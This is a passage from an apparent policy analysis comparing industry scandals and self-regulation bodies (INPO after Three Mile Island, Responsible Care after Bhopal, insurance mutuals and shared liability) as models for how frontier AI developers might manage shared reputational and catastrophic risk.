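Distrust of Volkswagen spread to other German cars, including petrol ones, so nationality seems to have mattered more than technical similarity. After the Chinese milk scandal, distrust stayed mostly within dairy, and exports of other Chinese food did not fall significantly. Contaminated milk gave people less reason to worry about noodles or tinned fruit than about other milk.

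Mini doesn't fit the explanation based on nationality. BMW owns Mini, but buyers think of it as British, so Bachmann and colleagues counted it as non-German. When they counted it as German instead, the estimated slowdown rose from 9.2 to 9.9 percentage points, which implies that Mini did at least as badly as the makes buyers considered German. But Mini is one small brand and may have had unrelated problems.

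Firms often create the shared label themselves. In an INSEAD Knowledge article, a co-author of the Volkswagen study points out that national chambers of commerce help companies enter foreign markets with joint, country-based advertising. The article advises companies that have long shared a reputation in this way to plan for a scandal at one of the others.

Chinese exporters lost less where buyers knew more about who was responsible. Bai and colleagues estimated this knowledge by comparing how often people in each market searched Google for "Sanlu" and for "2008 Chinese milk scandal". Where searches for the company were relatively common, as in Japan and Hong Kong, exports of the affected products by untested firms fell by about 15%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Where they were less common, as in the United States and Britain, exports fell by about 41%. The difference between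 these two declines is also uncertain, and places that search for a Chinese company by name may have closer ties to China. Still, the result is consistent with the models, in which spillover is smaller when buyers can tell which firm is to blame.

Firms that passed a government inspection did no better than firms that inspectors never visited, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. A lack of benefit would not be surprising. Foreign newspapers, unlike Chinese ones, usually did not print the full list of contaminated firms, so many foreign buyers would not have known which firms had failed. Those who did know may not have trusted inspectors from a system that had just missed the contamination. A safety certificate could likewise fail to help AI developers if buyers don't know which developers passed or don't trust the certifier.

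New exporters suffered more than established ones, which had track records that buyers could rely on. The supply chain also mattered, especially where separate companies produced and processed the milk, because buyers could not easily rule out that a clean company shared a supplier with a contaminated one.

### When rivals gain

The competition effect also occurred in the Volkswagen case, since the innocent makes gained customers from Volkswagen even as they lost other customers. A rival gains overall if it wins more business from the culprit than it loses through distrust of the group. When India's shops stopped selling Maggi instant noodles in 2015 because of a safety recall, for example, urban households bought more of other brands' noodles.

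Naumovska and Lavie (2021), in *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct*, looked for both effects among 242 listed American packaged-software companies. They measured how much each company's products overlapped with those of a company accused of financial misconduct, then examined each company's share returns and who bought its shares. They found that close competitors could gain from the accusation, while other companies in the same industry tended to lose. A company could come under suspicion just for being in the same broad category, but it needed a similar product to attract the accused company's customers.

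The result also depended on how finely investors distinguished between companies. As product overlap increased, sophisticated investors, who classify markets in more detail, added more to their holdings in innocent companies than other investors did. According to Bocconi University, Naumovska and Lavie advise close competitors to stress detailed similarities between products, and more distant companies to stress that their whole line of business is different. A later paper, *The spillover effects of financial misconduct on the value of cash*, also found evidence of both effects and gave product similarity a central role.

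*Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that when a firm was accused of fraud, its rivals' shareholders gained in less competitive industries and lost in more competitive ones. One likely reason is that each rival gets more of the accused firm's customers when there are fewer firms to share them. Spillover losses were larger when the accusation was more severe and when the rival's affairs were hard for outsiders to assess.

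An accounting fraud gives customers little reason to doubt a rival's software, whereas a hidden fault in a product can make them doubt similar products. These findings therefore don't mean that BMW, as a close competitor, should have gained from Volkswagen's scandal. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, help explain the difference by proposing that investors first decide whether misconduct reflects on the industry as a whole, then how far that judgment applies to each firm. If investors blame only the culprit at the first step, no doubts about rivals offset the competition effect.

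Frontier AI has few developers, and many customers could switch between them, so rivals are more likely to gain from an ordinary failure such as a billing scandal. A disaster that seemed to come from how all developers train their models would be closer to the milk scandal, because it would be severe and outsiders would struggle to check whether the other models were safe.

### Measuring spillover among AI developers

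A similar study of AI would need a comparison group. Bachmann and colleagues could use Japanese and American cars because a scandal about German engineering did not taint them, but the public may regard all AI developers as part of one group. Researchers could compare developers that differ visibly, such as American and Chinese ones. To measure damage to the whole industry, they would need to compare AI with other software that companies buy from the same budgets.

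Researchers would also need monthly figures for each developer's revenue, usage, prices and cancelled contracts, starting well before the scandal. The figures should distinguish customers who switch to a rival from those who stop using AI or put off buying it, because a total for each developer would mix the competition effect with lost trust. If a rival released a much better model in the month of the scandal, its sales could rise even if trust in AI had collapsed. Researchers would therefore also have to estimate how much customers value a model's abilities, as Bachmann and colleagues did for cars' engines and size.

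Share prices are less useful for AI than for cars, since several developers have had no traded shares. Private funding rounds are too infrequent to show what happened in a particular week. Even a newly listed developer would need more than a year of trading before its shares could be studied in the same way, because the Volkswagen study used about 250 trading days to establish each share's normal behaviour. Large technology companies have traded shares, but AI may be only part of their value. If AI were a fifth of a company's value, a 10% fall in the value of its AI business would lower the share price by 2%, which is easy to miss among ordinary movements. Amazon both builds its own models and invests in Anthropic, so a scandal at Anthropic could affect Amazon's shares both as a competitor and as an investor.

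Researchers should measure trust separately, ideally through regular surveys that ask about each developer by name and begin before anything goes wrong. They should also keep a separate record of lawmakers' reactions, listing which new rules apply only to the culprit and which apply to everyone. One scandal with three or four innocent developers would give a very rough estimate, so researchers would have to combine several incidents, as Naumovska and Lavie did with accusations against software companies. For each incident, independent testers should check the other developers' models for the same fault. Otherwise, a study could count a justified loss of trust as a spillover, as the Volkswagen study may have done with Mercedes-Benz.

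## Three Mile Island and the nuclear operators' mutual inspection

In 1979, the accident at one utility's plant, Three Mile Island, made the public and the government question whether anyone should run reactors at all. This was a worse threat to American reactor owners than the lost sales that innocent carmakers and dairies suffered. The owners responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members. Trout offers it as a precedent for frontier AI developers.

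### An accident at one plant

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there made a similar mistake without serious harm, but no warning of this reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

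Utilities ordered 237 reactors from 1965 to 1978, but the industry later suffered 97 cancellations, billions of dollars in lost capital and a severe loss of public trust, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) by Ellis, a former head of INPO. The Three Mile Island accident cannot explain all the cancellations, because rising costs and slow growth in demand had already led utilities to abandon many projects. But it hurt owners who had no part in it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied nuclear power as a possible model for oil companies, concluded that the public reaction to the accident had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades.

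Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", as Rees puts it in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO. Afterwards, the owners saw the least safe utilities as a threat to them all. The book's title refers to this shared threat, which matches the weak-link model of reputation.

The utilities were also under pressure from the government. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities created INPO two months later, in December 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had mostly left utilities to decide how to organise and manage their plants. According to the National Academies, it considered stricter regulation in the early 1980s, while the industry was building up its own programme. The utilities faced both a threat to their shared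 reputation and a threat of regulation, so it is unclear from this history whether either would have been enough alone.

Shared exposure also gave nuclear operators a reason to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that other reactor owners pressed the two sides to settle, and that they abruptly did.

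### How the operators inspect one another

INPO's inspections are meant to correct the failings that investigators found at Three Mile Island. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists four themes that Rees drew from the presidential commission's advice: management involvement, shared norms of conduct, learning from experience, and professionalism.

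The National Commission described the system as it stood in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing their report. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked into maintenance, training and how the plant corrected its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they encouraged people to tick boxes. It shared useful lessons with the other plants on a private website, without naming the plant they came from.

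INPO's work cost $99 million in 2010, or about $950,000 per reactor. Each utility paid according to how many reactors it owned, so none could leave the expense to the others. INPO could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected because it matched the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and read out every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, another 40% to 50% got a 2, and most of the others got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it there and then. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Other executives could offer to lend staff to a struggling plant, and they had good reason to, because its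 failure could put them out of business too.

INPO reduced the danger its members posed to one another, and keeping its grades secret probably made plants more willing to reveal their faults. But because customers and voters never saw the grades, a careful utility could not use its record to distinguish itself from a careless one.

Besides embarrassment, utilities faced financial penalties through their insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers plant damage, decontamination and power interruptions. It charged sites with better INPO ratings less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, which none had tried to do, and the National Commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending its cover.

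INPO could also turn to the NRC. The two organisations met four times a year, and INPO notified the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. A utility that could perhaps put up with its peers' disapproval still needed the regulator's permission to run a reactor.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The details are public because the company's president (Austin, 1988) sent the NRC a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's directors about the plant's history.

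INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's top executives. It came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and found the management defensive. INPO raised the grade to a 4 after its next inspection, in October 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In its own interviews, the company later heard about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

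Six engineers, whom the company had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional, sent the NRC those reports after complaining to management without success. INPO inspected again in September 1987 and gave the plant another 5. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the directors that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the corporate leadership. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Later that year the NRC (1988) confirmed that its fine on Philadelphia Electric was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

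According to Pate's chronology, Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after INPO first gave it a grade of 5, and contractors' reports led to the shutdown order. For this plant, the chronology doesn't support the National Commission's claims that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown and that a grade of 5 triggers one. INPO had diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but private letters and the opinion of other executives had failed to fix it. INPO became much more powerful once the NRC had closed the plant, because the company then needed a recovery plan that the NRC would accept, and INPO and a panel of industry executives could say publicly or privately that the plan was inadequate.

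This suggests that an industry body for AI developers may find a careless member long before it can change that member's behaviour. It also shows the value of letting contractors and employees go directly to a regulator.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors became safer. The National Commission reported that over 30 years the industry had greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and had cut what it called "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level. Plants also ran more efficiently. INPO already existed in the 1980s, so these comparisons could understate or overstate its effect, depending on what happened in its first years.

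Insurance premiums give a rough idea of the earlier danger. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident, with damage to the core, in every 400 years of reactor operation. The government had estimated one in every 20,000 years, but a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. At the insurers' rate, about 100 reactors running for four decades would have had about ten such accidents. American power plants have had none since Three Mile Island, so either the risk fell a good deal or the insurers were too pessimistic about the future.

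It is much harder to say how much credit INPO deserves, because the NRC also tightened its requirements after the accident and operators gained decades of experience. Yue and Ingram could compare banks inside and outside the New York Clearing House, but every American utility with a reactor joined INPO, so no similar comparison is possible. The National Commission says that INPO "does appear to have helped". The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an inspector that depends on industry funding can be impartial.

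INPO and the NRC both missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, the plant whose earlier valve failure should have warned Three Mile Island's operators. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, through repeated visits by inspectors, and the NRC had let the plant postpone a check of the affected parts by several weeks. INPO had spent two decades spreading lessons between plants, but that could not help when the plant's own staff failed to recognise the corrosion.

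### When reactor owners had to compete

Utilities may have cooperated easily because they didn't compete. Most were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so a utility lost no customers by helping another run its reactor. AI developers, however, sell similar products to many of the same customers, and each may fear that a rival will use a safety agreement to catch up.

From the late 1990s, changes to American electricity markets provided a partial test. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared safety changes at the reactors that were sold with those at the reactors that were not. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the sold reactors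 generated more electricity.

Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, is more cautious and says that safety did not worsen and may have improved. One reason is that managers in a competitive market have a strong incentive to avoid incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that has to stop for ten days loses 240,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $12 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. A company that sells at market prices bears that loss itself, whereas a regulated utility may be able to pass some of it on to customers.

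Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither found that the sales made reactors more dangerous. Hausman also warned that some ageing plants might struggle to stay profitable in the long run, which could change their owners' incentives.

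These results weaken the objection but don't refute it. INPO was already about 20 years old when the sales began, and competitors may find it easier to maintain a common body than to start one. Hausman's comparison would also miss any decline in INPO that affected both groups of reactors equally. And the owners still had a great deal in common. As deregulation got under way, edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* reported the researcher Bier's warning that one serious accident would be disastrous for the whole industry.

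AI developers also compete differently from reactor owners. A reactor's electricity is interchangeable with any other plant's, and a reactor that stops for repairs can sell again when it restarts. An AI developer that delays a model for safety testing may lose customers permanently, and its inspectors would see secrets that rivals could use. The National Commission expected trade secrets and antitrust law to make an INPO for oil companies harder to create. Oil companies were also more numerous and varied than reactor owners, but frontier AI developers are not.

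### An insurer that the developers own

Trout's argument that developers will spend too little on preventing an "AI Three Mile Island" doesn't extend to everyday faults, which competition encourages developers to fix. A developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain customers, but one that took precautions against a rare catastrophe would not.

He also describes a problem that would remain even if developers cared only about the public good. Each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe to release, so the most optimistic one may release a model that the others would have held back. If five developers each had a 10% chance of mistaking an unsafe model for a safe one, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

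His remedy is a law requiring only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because Google or Microsoft would then insure itself and no outsider would check its safety.

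Commercial insurers would probably refuse to sell policies this large. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects some might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10%, but the market would fail well before $2 billion. He wants policymakers to use that failure to push the developers into forming a mutual, as reactor owners did with NEIL. If the developers refused, the government could threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would charge more than the mutual.

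Since no frontier developer could operate without insurance, the mutual could demand inspections and charge careless members more. The surcharge would work like the fine in the five-developer example. Members could also vote on the mutual's board, which would give them some say over one another's riskiest decisions. Government approval would protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

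Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI products, so he has a stake in the idea that insurance can make AI safer. The company did not fund the research. Other proposals would more obviously benefit the company, since he prefers a mutual and argues against making developers insure ordinary product failures.

Sceptics can point out that reactor owners already had insurance when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial companies, covered their liability for harm to the public. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums to what it finds. Trout concedes that the sceptics have a point, but takes this as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers with outside shareholders. One accident is weak evidence for that. NEIL also differs from the commercial pool in that it covers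 damage to its members' own plants rather than harm to the public, so its members have a strong interest in preventing the losses it covers. An AI catastrophe might leave the developer's own property untouched, so in this respect Trout's mutual would be more like the commercial pool.

AI insurance would also be hard to price. Reddy points out in a blog post that reactor designs changed slowly and failed in ways engineers understood, whereas AI systems change quickly and have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout replies that an insurer can require particular safeguards without knowing exactly how much they reduce the risk. It can also charge according to the scale of a company's operations. Charging for scale would discourage a developer from deploying its models so widely, but only the required safeguards would make it more careful with each one. Those safeguards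 would have to be good, and the people who know most about them work for the developers.

An insurer also needs to expect claims. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold 2025), a set of comments on a proposed policy report, argues that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law holds them liable for harm. If liability depends on negligence, courts usually compare a company's conduct with the industry's normal practice. Trout warns that a mutual covering the whole industry might then save money by keeping that practice undemanding. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis 2026), a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic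 harm.

Two billion dollars is also very little compared with the disasters the policy is supposed to prevent. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 8,000 times as much. Trout replies that beyond some level of damages, a larger bill would not make companies or insurers much more careful. That may be true of the mutual's inspectors, who would want to prevent a $2 billion loss in any case. The argument is less convincing when a precaution costs more than the policy would pay out.

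Established developers could also abuse their control of a mutual. If companies need insurance to train a frontier model, and the established developers own the only insurer, they could keep out a new rival by calling it unsafe. To prevent this, the government would need to hear appeals, or the joint pool would have to remain available as an alternative. Trout also takes seriously the worry that private inspectors could stop governments from developing their own expertise, but answers that insurers sometimes work out standards that governments later adopt.

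### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies owing larger shares. The developers would organise themselves. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools, agree to outside audits and perhaps form mutual insurers, and suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that they can.

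Suppose one of the five developers causes 3,000 in damage but can pay only 600. Under ordinary liability, the victims are not compensated for the other 2,400. Under Friedman's rule, the four innocent firms pay 600 each. Each of the five firms then loses 600, as in the original example, where outsiders blamed them all equally, so the incentives are the same. The rule gives the firms a reason to police each other, but it doesn't make any of them more careful on its own.

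Charging riskier firms larger shares could change this. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that buying the precaution cut a firm's share of its rivals' unpaid damages from 25% to 20%. The firm would save 120 whenever a rival caused a catastrophe, or an average of 24 a year, well above the precaution's cost of 10. But Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from a firm's computing power use, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, none of which the precaution would change. For the precaution to lower a firm's share, the formula would have to include the results of safety inspections, which someone would have to carry out.

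The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman would reduce it by making the responsible company pay everything it can before its rivals pay anything. He admits that this could destroy a company whose work might help prevent later disasters, and considers having rivals contribute sooner and the company repay them later. He also argues that some moral hazard already exists, because when a company cannot pay for a catastrophe, its victims bear the remaining losses. Making its rivals cover those losses would at least shift them to companies that can monitor it.

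Reactor owners are subject to a similar rule. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to carry insurance. Since a 1975 amendment, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute if an accident causes more harm than the responsible owner's insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that this arrangement made the owners each other's insurers, and that they founded INPO when Three Mile Island made them realise it. Trout draws the opposite lesson, because the rule did not lead the owners to police each other in the four years before the accident.

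The amounts support Trout's reading, at least for that period. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor under Price-Anderson, far less than it stood to lose if the public turned against nuclear power, and the claims from Three Mile Island never grew large enough to trigger the charge. Friedman's rule could impose much larger bills, so Price-Anderson doesn't show that such a rule would fail. But a company may ignore a bill that arrives only after a catastrophe, especially if its managers think a catastrophe unlikely. By contrast, it pays an insurance premium every year and will notice when the premium goes up after a bad inspection.

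## Bhopal and Responsible Care: self-regulation without penalties

American chemical companies faced a threat like the reactor owners' after one of them caused the 1984 Bhopal disaster. They responded with Responsible Care, a programme that at first had no inspectors and no real penalties. Unlike INPO, it covered only part of its industry, so economists have been able to compare participants with non-participants.

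### After Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an interest in sharing the blame, but insurers behaved as if he were right. Barnett and King quote a complaint from the time that underwriters were turning away anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

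King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Bhopal was the most prominent of several accidents in that decade, so it cannot explain the whole fall. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry.

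Drug companies also make chemicals, but they saw no need for a programme like Responsible Care. The public thought fairly well of them, even though a 1998 study estimated that side effects of medicines killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, suggests that patients notice when a medicine helps them, whereas most chemical companies sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about the risks of their products but not the benefits. AI developers are more like drug companies in this respect, since many people use their products directly.

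### What members had to do

The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices covering emergencies, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution and the safe use of products.

The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but specified no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

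Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first only a consultant saw the individual assessments, and companies had no deadline for implementing the codes. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow members to a board committee, which urged them to do more. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone.

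A trade association is in a weak position to punish its members, because it depends on their fees and they can leave. But the chemical distributors' association was much stricter. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and later nine more for refusing inspections. Nash explains that chemical manufacturers were already auditing their distributors, as Responsible Care required, and could stop doing business with any that fell short. Distributors preferred one recognised inspection to a separate one by each supplier.

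### What an accident did to other companies' shares

Barnett and King used share prices to measure how much chemical companies harmed one another. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants and refineries, and kept 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. They then used the same method as the Volkswagen study to measure how far the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations departed from their normal pattern in the five days after an accident at another company.

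Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1%, and after the programme began it was negligible. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period, so between Bhopal and Responsible Care, other companies lost roughly as much from an accident as the company that had it usually did.

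The improvement was in how accidents at member companies affected the rest of the industry. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the association cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards the difference disappeared. Companies that had stayed out benefited as much as those that had joined, so any company could have had the protection without joining. Barnett and King don't know why so many joined anyway. Large chemical companies may have pressed their suppliers, which were often chemical companies too, to join, but the evidence is anecdotal.

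Responsible Care may have worked by informing people. Its members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and helped one another respond to accidents. When people know little about a technology, even a small accident can seem like a warning of something worse. If they already know what a plant does and what could go wrong there, they infer less about other plants from an accident. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he still didn't expect the industry to be safe all the time.

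The figure for the years before Bhopal is weak because only about 4% of the observations, or about four accidents, are from then. The study also didn't measure how much members communicated. The improvement may instead be due to fading memories of Bhopal, although Barnett and King tested for this and found no clear effect. Fading memories also wouldn't easily explain why the improvement was concentrated in accidents at member companies.

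### Comparing members with non-members

The association's members were polluting less, but so was the rest of the industry. Total toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous each chemical is, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. To find out whether Responsible Care contributed, researchers have to compare members' progress with that of similar companies outside the programme over the same years. Judging a joint body of AI developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would require a similar comparison.

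King and Lenox based the comparison on a federal register in which plants report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, so that a large plant was not rated worse just because of its size.

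Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simplest analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, but this version relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. In another calculation, the yearly rate of emission cuts rose after 1989 by about 11 percentage points at non-members but only about 2 points at members. The safer conclusion is therefore that the programme failed to speed up members' progress, rather than that it slowed them down.

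One possible reason non-members progressed faster is that the programme drew campaigners' attention to companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress to public pressure and greater efficiency.

The emissions data may be unfair to members, who would have looked dirtier by comparison if they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did. The register also doesn't cover some things the programme probably changed. In interviews at 16 medium-sized member companies in 1995, some managers said Responsible Care had made little difference, while others called it a new way of thinking. But nearly all the companies had become more involved with their neighbours and demanded more of their distributors. Outsiders could notice these changes more easily than changes inside the plant.

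### Joining for cover or slackening once covered

Careless companies may have joined Responsible Care to disguise a poor record, a pattern economists call adverse selection. After an accident, a member could also argue in court that it had not been negligent, because it had followed the industry's accepted practice. King and Lenox found that members did pollute more than other companies with similar plants. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to belong, probably because the industry's bad reputation hurt them more.

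Most of the companies taking part in 1990 had presumably joined the association before the programme existed, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of that motive. They too polluted more than similar companies, but so did the companies that left. There was no rush of dirty companies into the programme or of clean ones out of it.

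There is little evidence for another possible explanation, moral hazard, in which members spent less on cutting pollution because membership reduced the pressure from campaigners and regulators. Members' improvement would then have slowed after 1989, but it continued at about the same pace while other companies sped up. Companies that joined or left also showed no clear change.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. An association can keep out companies that want to hide poor performance by checking their records before they join. To stop members from slackening, it has to keep inspecting them and penalise those that fall behind. King and Lenox recommend outside enforcers who know enough to judge a company's performance, citing the federal regulator that backed INPO.

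### More pollution but fewer accidents

Later research suggests that membership in Responsible Care may have made pollution worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel about four years of reductions.

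To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, the study used reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant in question. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less. Its plant in Louisiana would then be in the programme for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. This method works only if what Dow learned in New Jersey didn't also help it clean up the Louisiana plant.

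The conclusion depends heavily on such adjustments. An earlier version of the research, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reports that, before any adjustment, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% at other companies. Some adjustment is necessary because dirtier plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make, but the exact size of the estimated harm is doubtful.

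In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by its members, a reduction of 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

That estimate seems too high. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. For the programme to have prevented 2.99, members would have had about 4.3 without it, nearly four times the rate at other companies. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran compared members' plants with similar plants at other companies, they found a smaller reduction, 0.66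 accidents per 100 plants or roughly 30%, which is easier to believe.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results to the costs and benefits of each improvement for a company. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Managers can often prevent accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution, however, usually requires expensive equipment, and the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals on the register, so a company might gain nothing by emitting less of them. The programme seems to have helped most where companies already had their own reasons to improve.

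### Bringing in outside auditors

In the mid-1990s the association began offering members an outside review, and about half had accepted by July 2000. The reviewers checked, for example, whether a company had a plan for accidents during transport, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and could keep it private.

In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King says that the association at first resisted his findings with Lenox but then responded constructively, changing the programme's leadership, introducing outside verification and designing a system for disciplining members. The association had another reason to change the programme, which was that membership did little to show that a company went beyond the law. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that by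 2002 government rules covered 75% of what Responsible Care originally required, up from 13% in 1988.

Certification by independent auditors became compulsory in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but the programme still set no limit on emissions.

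Certification had no clear effect on either pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared how emissions changed at members' plants and at other plants once certification became compulsory. They found no statistically discernible difference across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no such difference in accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. But auditors can do little to reduce pollution if the rules don't set a limit on it.

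### A better reputation without better conduct

In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls Responsible Care a financial success because accidents did much less damage to other companies' shares after it began. But his earlier research with Lenox found that the programme neither attracted more responsible companies nor improved its members' performance. He worries that the public and regulators may give such programmes "undue credence".

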